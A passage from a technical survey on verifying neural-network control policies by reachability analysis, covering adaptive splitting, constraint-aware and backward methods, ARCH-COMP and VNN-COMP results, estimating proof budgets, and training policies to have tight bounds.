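Sidrane and Tumova compared TTT with the hand-set schedules on four problems. For the two car policies, the error below is the total computed volume over all steps divided by the total sampled volume.

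| Policy | One step at a time | Hand-set schedule | TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 37.7 in 10 s | 4.90 in 400 s | 3.89 in 117 s |
| 200 neurons | 37.9 in 11 s | 5.29 in 378 s | 4.43 in 131 s |

TTT took 71% and 65% less time than the hand-set schedules here, and 21% and 24% less on a pendulum and an oscillating cart, with similar or lower error. However, Sidrane and Tumova ran it with many budgets and picked runs that matched the hand-set schedule's error. A user who has to guess the budget may save less. A bigger budget usually, but not always, reduced the error. On the other hand, the times for the hand-set schedules leave out the trial runs used to design them.

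### Splitting boxes that grow too fast

TTT treats all the states at a given step alike. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split only the boxes of states that are spreading quickly, and can do so at any point along the trajectory. In each control period, their method does the following for every box:

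1. Bound the policy over the box with CROWN.
2. Follow the box for a fraction of the period, such as a tenth, and measure its growth.
3. Project its width at the end of the period. If this exceeds a limit, go back to the start of the period and halve every side.
4. Otherwise, follow the box to the end.

For example, a box 0.1 wide might grow to 0.108 in the first tenth of the period. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 1.08^10, or about 2.16, and end up 0.216 wide. With a limit of 0.2, the method would split it.

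Running CROWN usually takes longer than following a box, so the method has separate limits on how many times it can split a box and how many times it can recompute the policy's bounds. Once it reaches the limit on recomputing bounds, it reuses the linear bounds of a larger box for the smaller boxes inside it. These bounds remain valid and give a narrower range of actions on a smaller box.

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a theorem that explains what each kind of work achieves. If the policy updates its action continuously and there are no disturbances, the error after time t is at most

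e^(ct) × w + ℓ × (e^(ct) − 1)/c × δ.

Here w is the initial error, which is at most the width of the box, and δ is the largest error in the policy's bounds. The constant c is the rate at which boxes grow, and ℓ measures how strongly an error in the action affects the state. With c = 1, ℓ = 1, t = 2, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.74 + 0.32 = 1.06. Halving the box cuts the first term to 0.37. Splits that take little computation cannot bring the total below 0.32, however many are made, because that requires better bounds on the policy. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width shrinks over time without any splitting.

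They tested the method on a vehicle with four state variables and a policy with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each run could split a box at most twice.

| Splitting | Rounds that recompute the policy's bounds | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| Uniform | 2 | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| Adaptive | 2 | 3.33 s | 0.79 |

Recomputing the bounds had a larger effect than splitting adaptively. Recomputing roughly halved the volume and doubled the time, while adaptive splitting cut the time by 14% to 22%. The adaptive runs in the table limited the width of the vehicle's position to 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.25 cut the last run's time to 2.64 seconds but increased its volume to 0.99, which is larger than with uniform splitting.

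The gain was larger on a double integrator. The adaptive method reached an area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.010 in 3.15 seconds for an earlier method that cut the starting set into 16 equal pieces.

The method splits everything at the start, like a uniform grid, if the width limit is too small, and never splits if the limit is too large. The growth test also can't distinguish loose bounds from real spreading, so if the policy steers nearby states apart, the method keeps splitting even where its bounds are already accurate. Halving every side also becomes impractical when there are many state variables. A graphics processor can follow many pieces at once, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports that splitting this way gave much tighter bounds with a modest increase in time.

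### Choosing the faces of the enclosing shape

A box fits badly when the true set lies at an angle to the axes, as the rotating square did. Entesari and Fazlyab use a polytope instead and derive the directions of its faces from the weights of the policy and the system. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and one face of the input set is c·x ≤ d. If W is invertible, the output satisfies

(cW⁻¹)·y ≤ d + (cW⁻¹)·b,

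so cW⁻¹ is the direction of the new face. When W is a rotation by 45 degrees, each face also turns by 45 degrees and the enclosure fits the square exactly. If W isn't invertible, the method uses its pseudoinverse, which may give only approximately the right directions. After each ReLU layer, it adds one face per neuron, because no output can be negative.

The number of faces grows with every layer, so the method removes one of any two faces whose directions are very similar. In the experiments, that meant directions within about 11 degrees of each other.

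The method positions each face with the branch-and-bound search described earlier. It computes every polytope directly from the starting box, not from another polytope, so wrapping doesn't accumulate and a badly chosen face loosens the set only at that step.

On a double integrator, the method solved 74 optimisation problems in 10 seconds. Three earlier methods solved 24 each and took 1 to 6 seconds, but their sets were noticeably looser. On a quadrotor with six state variables and 12 steps, the new method solved 426 problems in 214 seconds. One earlier method took 2,170 seconds, another took 19, and uniform splitting had not finished after 27 hours.

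Entesari and Fazlyab show the tightness in plots but don't report error ratios. The quadrotor's sets fit closely even at the last step, but its starting box was at most 0.1 wide in any variable. Because the method splits this box, a larger one with many variables could take exponentially longer.

### Refining only when a constraint is at risk

A very loose set does no harm if it stays away from anything dangerous. The methods above ignore this, because they don't use the safety constraint. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, present a method called CARV that does:

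1. Compute the next set from the previous one in a single step.
2. If the set doesn't touch the unsafe region, continue.
3. If it does, look back up to k steps for a set that an earlier refinement tightened, and recompute the current set directly from there.
4. If the new set still touches the unsafe region, go back to the starting set and compute a chain of symbolic sets in jumps of up to k steps, ending at the current step.
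5. If that fails too, stop with the verdict "undecided".

Like CARV, counterexample-guided refinement starts from a possible violation, but it then replays a path to check whether the violation is real. CARV has no such check, so if the policy is unsafe, it tries every available refinement and still returns "undecided". It therefore makes sense to run simulations first.

In the main test, a ground robot had to avoid two round obstacles for 52 steps.

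| Method | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting set into 648 pieces | 540 s | proved |
| Compute every set directly from the start | ran out of memory after 390 s | none |
| Symbolic set every 10 steps | 9.7 s | undecided |
| CARV with k = 10 | 9.3 s | proved |

The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV, but two of its sets touched an obstacle near the end. CARV used only one-step calculations until about step 35, when a set first touched the second obstacle. CARV then built a chain of jumps that ended at that step.

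CARV was also less sensitive than the fixed schedule to the choice of k. Both failed with k below 8, and CARV took longer than usual there because it kept trying to refine. Both succeeded at k = 8, but only CARV continued to succeed as k increased to 24.

Rober and How then enlarged the obstacles to see how much margin each method had. The fixed schedule, with its best setting of k = 8, failed when the radii grew by 0.002. Splitting worked for increases of up to 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with k = 10 and up to 0.29 with k = 24, close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that uses boxes.

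*Closing the Loop* (2026) also uses one-step sets by default and symbolic sets as a refinement. The symbolic calculation reuses the loose one-step sets because its relaxations need a range for every variable at every step.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also start from the unsafe set and compute its backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the policy would drive the system into the unsafe set. If an overapproximation of the backward reachable set contains no starting state, the system is safe.

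Choosing where to relax the policy is difficult because a relaxation is tight only over a small region, and the states that lead to the unsafe set aren't yet known. Earlier methods relaxed the policy over every state from which some permitted action would lead to the unsafe set, whether or not the policy takes that action. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) starts with the same region but uses the result to narrow it, relaxes the policy again over the smaller region, and repeats.

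Suppose the next state is x + u, the policy is u = ReLU(x), and actions can range from 0 to 4. The unsafe set is [2, 3]. The policy doubles positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged, so the true backward set is [1, 1.5].

1. If any action is possible, x could lie anywhere in [−2, 3].
2. Over this interval, ReLU(x) is at most 0.6x + 1.2 and at least x. The next state is therefore at most 1.6x + 1.2, and this must be at least 2, so x ≥ 0.5. The next state is also at least 2x, and this must be at most 3, so x ≤ 1.5.
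3. Over [0.5, 1.5], the neuron is always active. The bounds are now exact and give [1, 1.5].

This is similar to clipping, and the loop can stall. If the unsafe set is [−1, 1], the true backward set is [−1, 0.5], but the loop only approaches [−1, 1]. CROWN's adaptive rule repeatedly sets the neuron's lower slope to 0, which doesn't exclude any points between 0.5 and 1. Splitting the region at zero would fix this.

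Everett and colleagues tested DRIP on a double integrator, going back five steps in time. DRIP reduced the error at the last step by a factor of 371 compared with an earlier method, and both took about 0.3 seconds. A version that used boxes stopped improving after five iterations. The full version uses polytopes and chooses the directions of their new faces based on the unsafe set. It also writes each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, so CROWN can bound the policy over the polytope without first enclosing it in a box.

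In a second test, a ground robot had to avoid an obstacle. After 15 iterations, the one-step backward set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so only a robot already in the obstacle could be there one step later. This proves that a robot starting anywhere outside the obstacle cannot hit it in any number of steps.

The number of faces on the polytopes can grow quickly. With two state variables and five iterations per step, the first backward set has up to 24 faces, the second up to 124 and the fifth up to 15,624. Enclosing the polytopes in a simpler shape at each step would stop this growth but loosen the bounds. Everett and colleagues didn't need to do this in their tests.

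DRIP also requires a linear model of the system. For linear systems with ReLU policies, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) gives a way to compute the backward sets exactly.

### Combining forward and backward sets

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends DRIP to nonlinear systems. Its version, DRiPy, bounds the system's equations with a method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), then solves mixed-integer programs to find a box around the backward set. DRiPy starts with the system's whole operating region, so it doesn't need limits on the actions. It repeats the calculation until the box's volume barely changes or it reaches 10 iterations.

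They compared DRiPy with a method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) that mixes concrete and symbolic backward sets. The table gives the volume after five backward steps for the medium-sized policy in each benchmark.

| System | Earlier method | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 0.157 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
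| Car | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 373,000 in 1,903 s | 25,700 in 91 s | 125 in 1,060 s |

Part of the difference arises because the earlier method's solver often ran out of time and returned loose bounds. That method also needed a coarser setting to handle the aircraft at all. Repeating the narrowing takes an unpredictable amount of time. For the car, it took 125 seconds with the medium policy but 1,898 seconds with the small one.

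To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, FABRIC divides the time horizon, computing forward sets for the first F steps and backward sets for the last B. The forward sets must not touch the unsafe set, and the last forward set must not touch any of the backward sets.

FABRIC can also prove that the system reaches a goal, by showing that the last forward set lies inside a backward set of the goal. This backward set must be an inner approximation, because an overapproximation could include states that miss the goal, which would make the proof unsound.

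To find an inner set, FABRIC samples the overapproximated set and keeps the samples that lead to the goal. It fits a large box among them and uses forward analysis to check that the whole box leads to the goal. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) had already proposed choosing the largest part of the overapproximated set that passes this check. An earlier tool, introduced in *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026), found a larger inner set than FABRIC did for the cart but no usable one for the car or the aircraft.

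The next table compares FABRIC with forward analysis alone, again for the medium-sized policies. One forward run checks both properties, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Steps (F + B) | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

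For the car, replacing three of the 50 forward steps with backward steps made checking each property more than four times as fast. This suggests that forward analysis spent most of its time on the last few steps. For the cart, forward analysis was already so fast that the backward steps only added work. For the aircraft, FABRIC was faster for the avoid property but slower for the reach property, and checking both took almost twice as long as forward analysis. Finding inner sets is a likely reason, since it took more than 5,000 seconds for five backward steps in a separate test.

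Akinwande and colleagues chose F and B by hand. A good choice depends on where forward analysis becomes slow, and an engineer may not know that before running the analysis.

### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What the user supplies | How it can waste time |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | a time budget | tightens sets that are far from any danger |
| Contraction-guided splitting | a width limit and two depth limits | splits boxes whose bounds are already accurate |
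| Adaptive polytopes | an accuracy target and a similarity threshold | positions faces that don't affect the verdict |
| CARV | the unsafe set and the longest jump | tries every refinement on an unsafe policy |
| DRIP | the unsafe set, limits on the actions and a number of iterations | repeats after the set has stopped shrinking |
| FABRIC | the unsafe set or goal, an operating region, F and B | adds backward steps to an easy forward problem |

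The first three methods compute reachable sets without needing the unsafe set, so an engineer who moves an obstacle can check the same sets against its new position. The sets CARV didn't refine may be too loose for this. DRIP's sets depend on the obstacle but not on the starting states, so they suit a robot that may start anywhere in a room with fixed obstacles.

Some of the methods could be combined. Rober and How suggest using TTT's budget rule to choose CARV's longest jump, and Everett and colleagues note that DRIP can be used with splitting.

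The published times don't show which method is fastest. Four of the six papers test a double integrator, but they use different policies. The CARV paper reports the time to prove a constraint, while the DRIP paper reports the error of a backward reachable set.

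## Estimating the cost and choosing a tool

A fair comparison needs the same problems and the same computer. ARCH-COMP, a yearly event for tools that verify continuous systems, provides both, and one of its categories covers neural network policies in control loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results, for four tools on twelve benchmarks:

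- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the policy and the physical system.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the policy with CROWN and follows the physical system with Taylor models.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the policy and Taylor models for the physical system.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes. It has results for only five benchmarks, and it assumes that the policy updates its action continuously, so they aren't directly comparable.

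Each team submits its tool in a Docker container, a package with all the software the tool needs, and every container runs on the same 64-core server. The event isn't meant to rank the tools, and the times should be compared with care because teams choose different settings for each benchmark and the times don't include that work. Sasaki and colleagues also warn that some tools use faster programming languages than others. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, and CROWN-Reach could use one to bound policies faster.

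The choice of tool hardly matters on the easier problems. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance, and between 3 and 7 seconds to prove a property of a rotating body.

### Better representations or more pieces

Harder problems separate the tools. The table shows three of them, with the number of pieces where a tool split the starting set.

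| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | undecided | proved, 67 s, 225 pieces | proved, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Oscillating cart (TORA), ReLU policy | proved, 9 s | proved, 3 s, 12 pieces | proved, 66 s, 240 pieces |

The quadrotor must settle near a target height within 50 control steps. Its starting position and velocity are uncertain in all three directions, giving six uncertain variables. CORA's polynomial zonotopes could track the whole starting set without splitting it. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long because it had to split the set, dividing each position variable into eight intervals and one velocity variable into two. Dividing all six variables into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces, so choosing which variables to leave unsplit was essential.

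JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property in 10 seconds, but only for a starting set 1% as wide as the full set in each of the six variables. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 100^6 runs, or a trillion. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 300,000 years. JuliaReach might manage somewhat larger boxes, but splitting can't make up for such a large difference in precision.

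The result is reversed on the double pendulum. CORA stopped after six seconds with the verdict "undecided", while the other two tools succeeded by splitting. Polynomial zonotopes may still suit the problem, because CORA can also split, as it did on a navigation problem, and Sasaki and colleagues don't mention trying that here.

The double pendulum also shows that the number of pieces is a poor measure of running time. JuliaReach used about a third as many pieces as CROWN-Reach but took 12 times as long. It spent 11 seconds on each piece, partly because it followed the physical system with a very strict error tolerance. CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 seconds per piece, partly because it processed many pieces in parallel.

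For the oscillating cart, JuliaReach proved a property of each of two smooth policies in about 0.1 seconds without splitting. Its developers say the approximation error for the ReLU policy is hard to control. But the ReLU problem also has a wider starting set and lasts 20 seconds instead of 5, so the activation function may not be the main source of the difficulty.

Better programming can help as much as a better algorithm. The 2026 event used the same twelve benchmarks and server as the 2025 event, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes. The returning tools proved almost exactly the same properties as in 2025, but JuliaReach was faster because its developers had reworked its Taylor model software. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the oscillating cart.

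### What remains unsolved

No tool has proved the spacecraft docking property. A spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the property, the only nonlinear one in the set. The spacecraft can also start within 2% of the speed limit. At the nearest starting position the distance is 99 metres, so the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. A bound that is even slightly loose will cross the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198.

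CORA's reachable set for docking also grew uncontrollably over the 40 control steps, even though its simulations looked stable. A simpler safety property wouldn't stop this growth.

The other open problem is CartPole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so the verifier must follow 500 decisions, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the bounds looser. The target is also small, because the cart's position and the pole's angle must both end up within 0.001 of zero.

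CORA proved the CartPole property in 227 seconds for a starting set 40% as wide as the full set in each of the four variables. Three pieces of that width cover each side of the full set, so 81 pieces cover all of it. If each took 227 seconds, the whole proof would take about five hours. But the outer pieces could be harder to verify than the central one, because the policy has to correct larger errors there.

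### How large the policies are

The policies in ARCH-COMP are all small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Most of the starting sets are narrow. The benchmark based on VerticalCAS, for example, starts with the intruder's relative altitude in a band only four feet wide and the vertical speed fixed at one of four values. It lasts ten steps, and the tools assume a fixed rule for how the pilot accelerates. They solve each case in less than half a second. Sydney Katz and colleagues needed ten days for their version because they covered the whole state space and every response in their model.

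Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they only have to check one decision, because overapproximation error can't build up over repeated steps. VNN-COMP, the competition for this kind of problem, includes an image classifier called VGGNet16 with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 parameters in an ACAS Xu network. These problems can be easier than the parameter count suggests, because some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change.

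### Results for single decisions

In VNN-COMP, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or for finding a genuine violation, gets nothing for an undecided result, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Teams tune their own tools and choose among cloud computers that cost about the same to rent.

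The table shows the top six tools of 2026 in the main track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2025 scores come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 scores come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
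| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound. It produced no wrong results in the main track.

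α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. The results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for violations and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole region without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. On a set of image classifiers, most of them trained to make verification easier, it proved 21 properties and the best tools proved 25. An engineer who controls the training may therefore need little splitting.

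Other networks remain difficult even for the leading tools. One benchmark has 60 problems from image classifiers trained for provable robustness, including some that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

The tests behind this benchmark show that network size alone doesn't predict verification time. With small changes to the images, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of problems for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. With changes four times as large, it timed out on only 1.3% of problems at each width. The networks in that second test were trained for the larger changes, so the tests differed in training as well as in the size of the changes.

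### Why it helps to try more than one tool

In 2026, α,β-CROWN averaged about 98 points out of 100 per benchmark, which makes it a sensible first choice for single decisions. A tool with a low total can still do well on a particular benchmark. For example, nnenum came eleventh overall but solved all 62 problems in a benchmark about predicting when aircraft parts will wear out.

Total scores can also hide differences between individual problems. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran several verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. They ran the tools as an ordinary user would, without adapting them to each benchmark, and found that no tool was best on every problem. They found the same in the 2022 competition results, where nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN,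 both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other couldn't.

König and colleagues suggest running several verifiers in parallel and stopping when one finds an answer. This uses more computing power but protects against a bad choice of verifier. CORA and CROWN-Reach, run in parallel on separate servers, would together have solved every problem in the ARCH-COMP table above within 67 seconds. Either tool alone would have left one problem undecided or taken nearly an hour on another.

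Practical restrictions may narrow the choice first. König and colleagues found that most of the verifiers they considered support only ReLU networks. CORA requires a MATLAB licence, and α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems. NeuralSAT's developers say it works without tuning, but in 2026 it gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Estimating a budget

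A few short runs can give a rough idea of how long a proof will take. In this invented example, a drone must stay below 10 metres, and four variables of its starting state are uncertain. The verifier takes 6 seconds to follow each region to the end, whatever its size.

1. **Look for a violation.** Simulate the system from the corners of the starting set and from random states inside it. If a simulation breaks the rule, there is nothing to prove. Here the highest simulated altitude is 9.2 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.8.
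2. **Time one region.** Run the verifier on the whole starting set. It takes 6 seconds and gives an upper bound of 15.6 metres. The looseness is about 15.6 − 9.2 = 6.4 metres and has to fall to 0.8 or less.
3. **Split once.** Halve the starting set along each variable in turn. Suppose that only the cuts in altitude and vertical speed make a clear difference. Make both of these cuts together, which gives four pieces. The loosest piece now has a looseness of 2.56 metres, so one round of splitting reduces it by a factor of 2.5.
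4. **Extrapolate.** Two more rounds should reduce the looseness to 1.02 and then 0.41 metres. Three rounds produce 4^3 = 64 pieces, which take 384 seconds. Halving all four variables each time would produce 4,096 pieces and take almost seven hours.
5. **Test the estimate.** Run the verifier on one piece of the final size, chosen from the part of the starting set where the simulated drone flew highest. If the result is still "undecided", the estimate is too low.

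The trials take 14 runs of the verifier, or 84 seconds. Searching for a violation is often quick too. In ARCH-COMP, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to find a violation for the double pendulum's other policy, by starting with every variable at its highest value.

Adaptive splitting may need fewer runs than this estimate. If the verifier can discard half of the pieces after each round, it bounds 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29 regions in 174 seconds. If it can't discard any until the last round, it bounds 85 regions in 510 seconds, which is slower than splitting into all 64 pieces at the start.

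A small error in the reduction factor can change the estimate a lot. If the factor were 1.8 instead of 2.5, the proof would need a fourth round, with 256 pieces and about 26 minutes of computation. The factor can also change as the pieces shrink. In the POLAR quadrotor test described earlier, halving the starting set's radius from 0.4 to 0.2 made the remainder 46 times narrower, but halving it again made it only about four times narrower. Measuring a second round on the loosest piece is therefore worthwhile before starting a long run.

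The simulations may also miss the drone's true maximum altitude. If they do, the real margin is smaller than 0.8 metres, and the proof may need more rounds.

Sometimes the reachable set grows so large that the analysis stops before the final step, so there is no final bound to measure. The engineer can then shrink the starting set until the proof succeeds and count how many pieces of that size would cover the original, as in the CartPole estimate.

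## Acting on an undecided result and checking a positive one

After an "undecided" verdict, it makes sense to look for a real violation first, then find out which part of the analysis is loose, and only then decide what to change. More computing time is one option, but it does not help if the policy is unsafe.

### Look for a real violation

Sasaki and colleagues report that, for most ARCH-COMP benchmarks, CORA simulates random runs and, if one violates the specification, checks that run with reachability analysis. The check is necessary because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a false violation.

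Random runs can easily miss a rare failure. In a test from *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, a quadcopter followed a planned path past an obstacle for 100 steps and collided in only seven of a million simulations. At that rate, 1,000 simulations have less than a 1% chance of including a collision, and about 430,000 are needed for a 95% chance. The computed reachable set touched the obstacle straight away. The paper describes this as certifying that a collision is possible, but on its own it only makes the verdict "undecided". The seven simulated collisions are the proof of danger here.

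A guided search usually needs far fewer runs. Projected gradient descent starts from a state in the region and computes which small change to that state would bring the system closer to a violation. It makes that change, moves the state back into the region if it has left, and repeats. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses the violations found by such searches as training data.

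### Find out which part is loose

If no violation turns up, the next step is to plot simulated trajectories inside the computed sets. If the trajectories come almost as close to the limit as the sets do, the sets are already tight and the policy has very little margin. If the trajectories stay far from the limit, the bounds are probably too loose.

The step at which the two separate also helps identify the cause. A large gap after one step points to the bounds on the policy or on the physical system (the plant). A gap that starts small and grows by a similar factor at each step suggests wrapping or a lost link between state and action.

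An engineer can confirm the cause by replacing the network bounds, the plant model and the enclosing shape with tighter versions, one at a time. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, and the next state is x − f(x) plus a small friction term, where f is the saturating policy from earlier, whose true range is [0, 0.5]. Friction changes the state by at most 0.01, but the verifier allows for 0.05. The next state must not exceed 0.6, and simulations never go above 0.51.

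The verifier starts with α-CROWN's interval for the policy's output, [−0.25, 0.75], and bounds the state and action together with a box, which allows any state in the box to be paired with any action in it.

| Change | Upper bound on the next state |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.30 |
| Exact bounds on the policy | 1 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| Accurate friction model | 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.26 |
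| Shape that links the action to the state | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |

Only the last change proves the property, so an engineer who assumed the network was the problem and switched to an exact solver would still have an undecided result. The last change uses CROWN's linear bound f(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.25, which gives x − f(x) ≤ 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5. As an interval, this bound is looser than α-CROWN's, because its minimum is −1.

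These tests can be rough because they are only meant to find the cause. They can cover just a few control steps, or use sampled outputs in place of an exact bound on the policy. The final proof must use sound bounds throughout. Sometimes no single change is enough, as with POLAR on the quadrotor.

### Refine, shrink the claim or change the policy

The remedy often follows from the cause. If the policy bounds are loose, use of a better relaxation or neuron splitting can tighten them. A loose plant model needs a more accurate approximation, and a loose shape can be improved with zonotopes or joined steps. Splitting the starting set can help in all three cases. In a test from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, splitting the set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the overapproximation from 91.9 to 27.6, while the time on a graphics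 processor rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

Shrinking the claim means proving the property for fewer starting states, a shorter time or smaller disturbances. The system then has to be operated within those limits. If the proof covers only 40% of the original range in each variable, as CORA's did for CartPole, something has to check that the system is within that range before the policy takes over.

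If the policy has almost no margin, or if its bounds are loose nearly everywhere, changing the policy may be the better option.

### Training a policy to have tight bounds

Ordinary training rewards a policy for what it does in individual states, so nothing discourages weights that produce loose bounds. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty on the size of the policy's output set. Their method builds on a standard algorithm that trains two networks together: the policy, and a critic that estimates the total future reward of an action. At each step, it does the following:

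1. Replace the observed state with a box of radius ε around it, which covers every possible sensor error up to ε.
2. Pass the box through the policy as a zonotope to get a set of possible actions.
3. Apply the action at the centre of this set and record the reward.
4. Update the policy to increase

Q(c) − (η/ε) × (ln w₁ + … + ln wₖ),

where Q(c) is the critic's estimate for the central action c, w₁ to wₖ are the widths of the action set in its k dimensions, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a width always earns the same bonus, however small the set already is.

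The widths include the real variation in the policy's actions and the looseness of the zonotope, so training reduces both. The policy becomes less sensitive to errors in the state, and the verifier's bounds become tighter.

Wendl and colleagues judged each policy by the lowest total reward that CORA could guarantee. On this measure, set-based training produced policies that CORA could verify under disturbances up to nine times as large as with standard training. The researchers also trained policies against individual attacks, which are specific harmful changes to the observed state. Those policies performed well under these attacks, but their guaranteed rewards were no better than those of standard policies.

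### The navigation benchmark

ARCH-COMP includes a navigation problem designed to show how training affects verification. A robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide and must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Its policy acts every 0.2 seconds, so it makes 30 decisions. The problem provides two versions of the policy, one with standard training and one with set-based training, and each has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table shows the 2026 results.

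| Tool | Standard policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-based policy, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. CORA may benefit most because the training method uses the same kind of set propagation, and the two share several developers. But the other tools use different methods and also did better on the set-based policy, so the improvement isn't specific to CORA. In separate tests by Wendl and colleagues, NNV could verify only the set-based policy, which took 1,903 seconds.

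### What the training costs

On three tasks, training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training when only the policy's output set was penalised. A version that also penalises the critic's output set took four to five times as long.

The more important drawback is worse performance. A policy that always takes the same action has an output set of width zero, so too strong a penalty pushes the policy towards ignoring its inputs. In a task where a quadrotor had to reach a target height, the policy trained with the penalty on actions alone was the most robust to large disturbances, but it flew more slowly and arrived later. With small disturbances or none, such policies can do worse than standard ones. The weight η and the balance between the two penalties therefore need tuning. The trained policy also still needs verification, because a small penalty does not prove that the policy meets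 its specification.

Other methods penalise different sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* penalises the total width of the reachable sets over many steps, so the penalty also covers how the plant spreads the states. For policies that act on camera images, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies the penalty only to the small network after a low-dimensional bottleneck, and only to width above a chosen limit.

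*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, uses a policy that can be bounded without looseness. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state, so the network takes one action throughout each box. When verification fails, the tool splits the boxes where the property fails and trains the policy again. On six classic control tasks, the resulting policies earned rewards competitive with those of conventionally trained policies. The bounds on the plant can still be loose, and the policy can't respond to differences within a box.

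### Why looser bounds can train better

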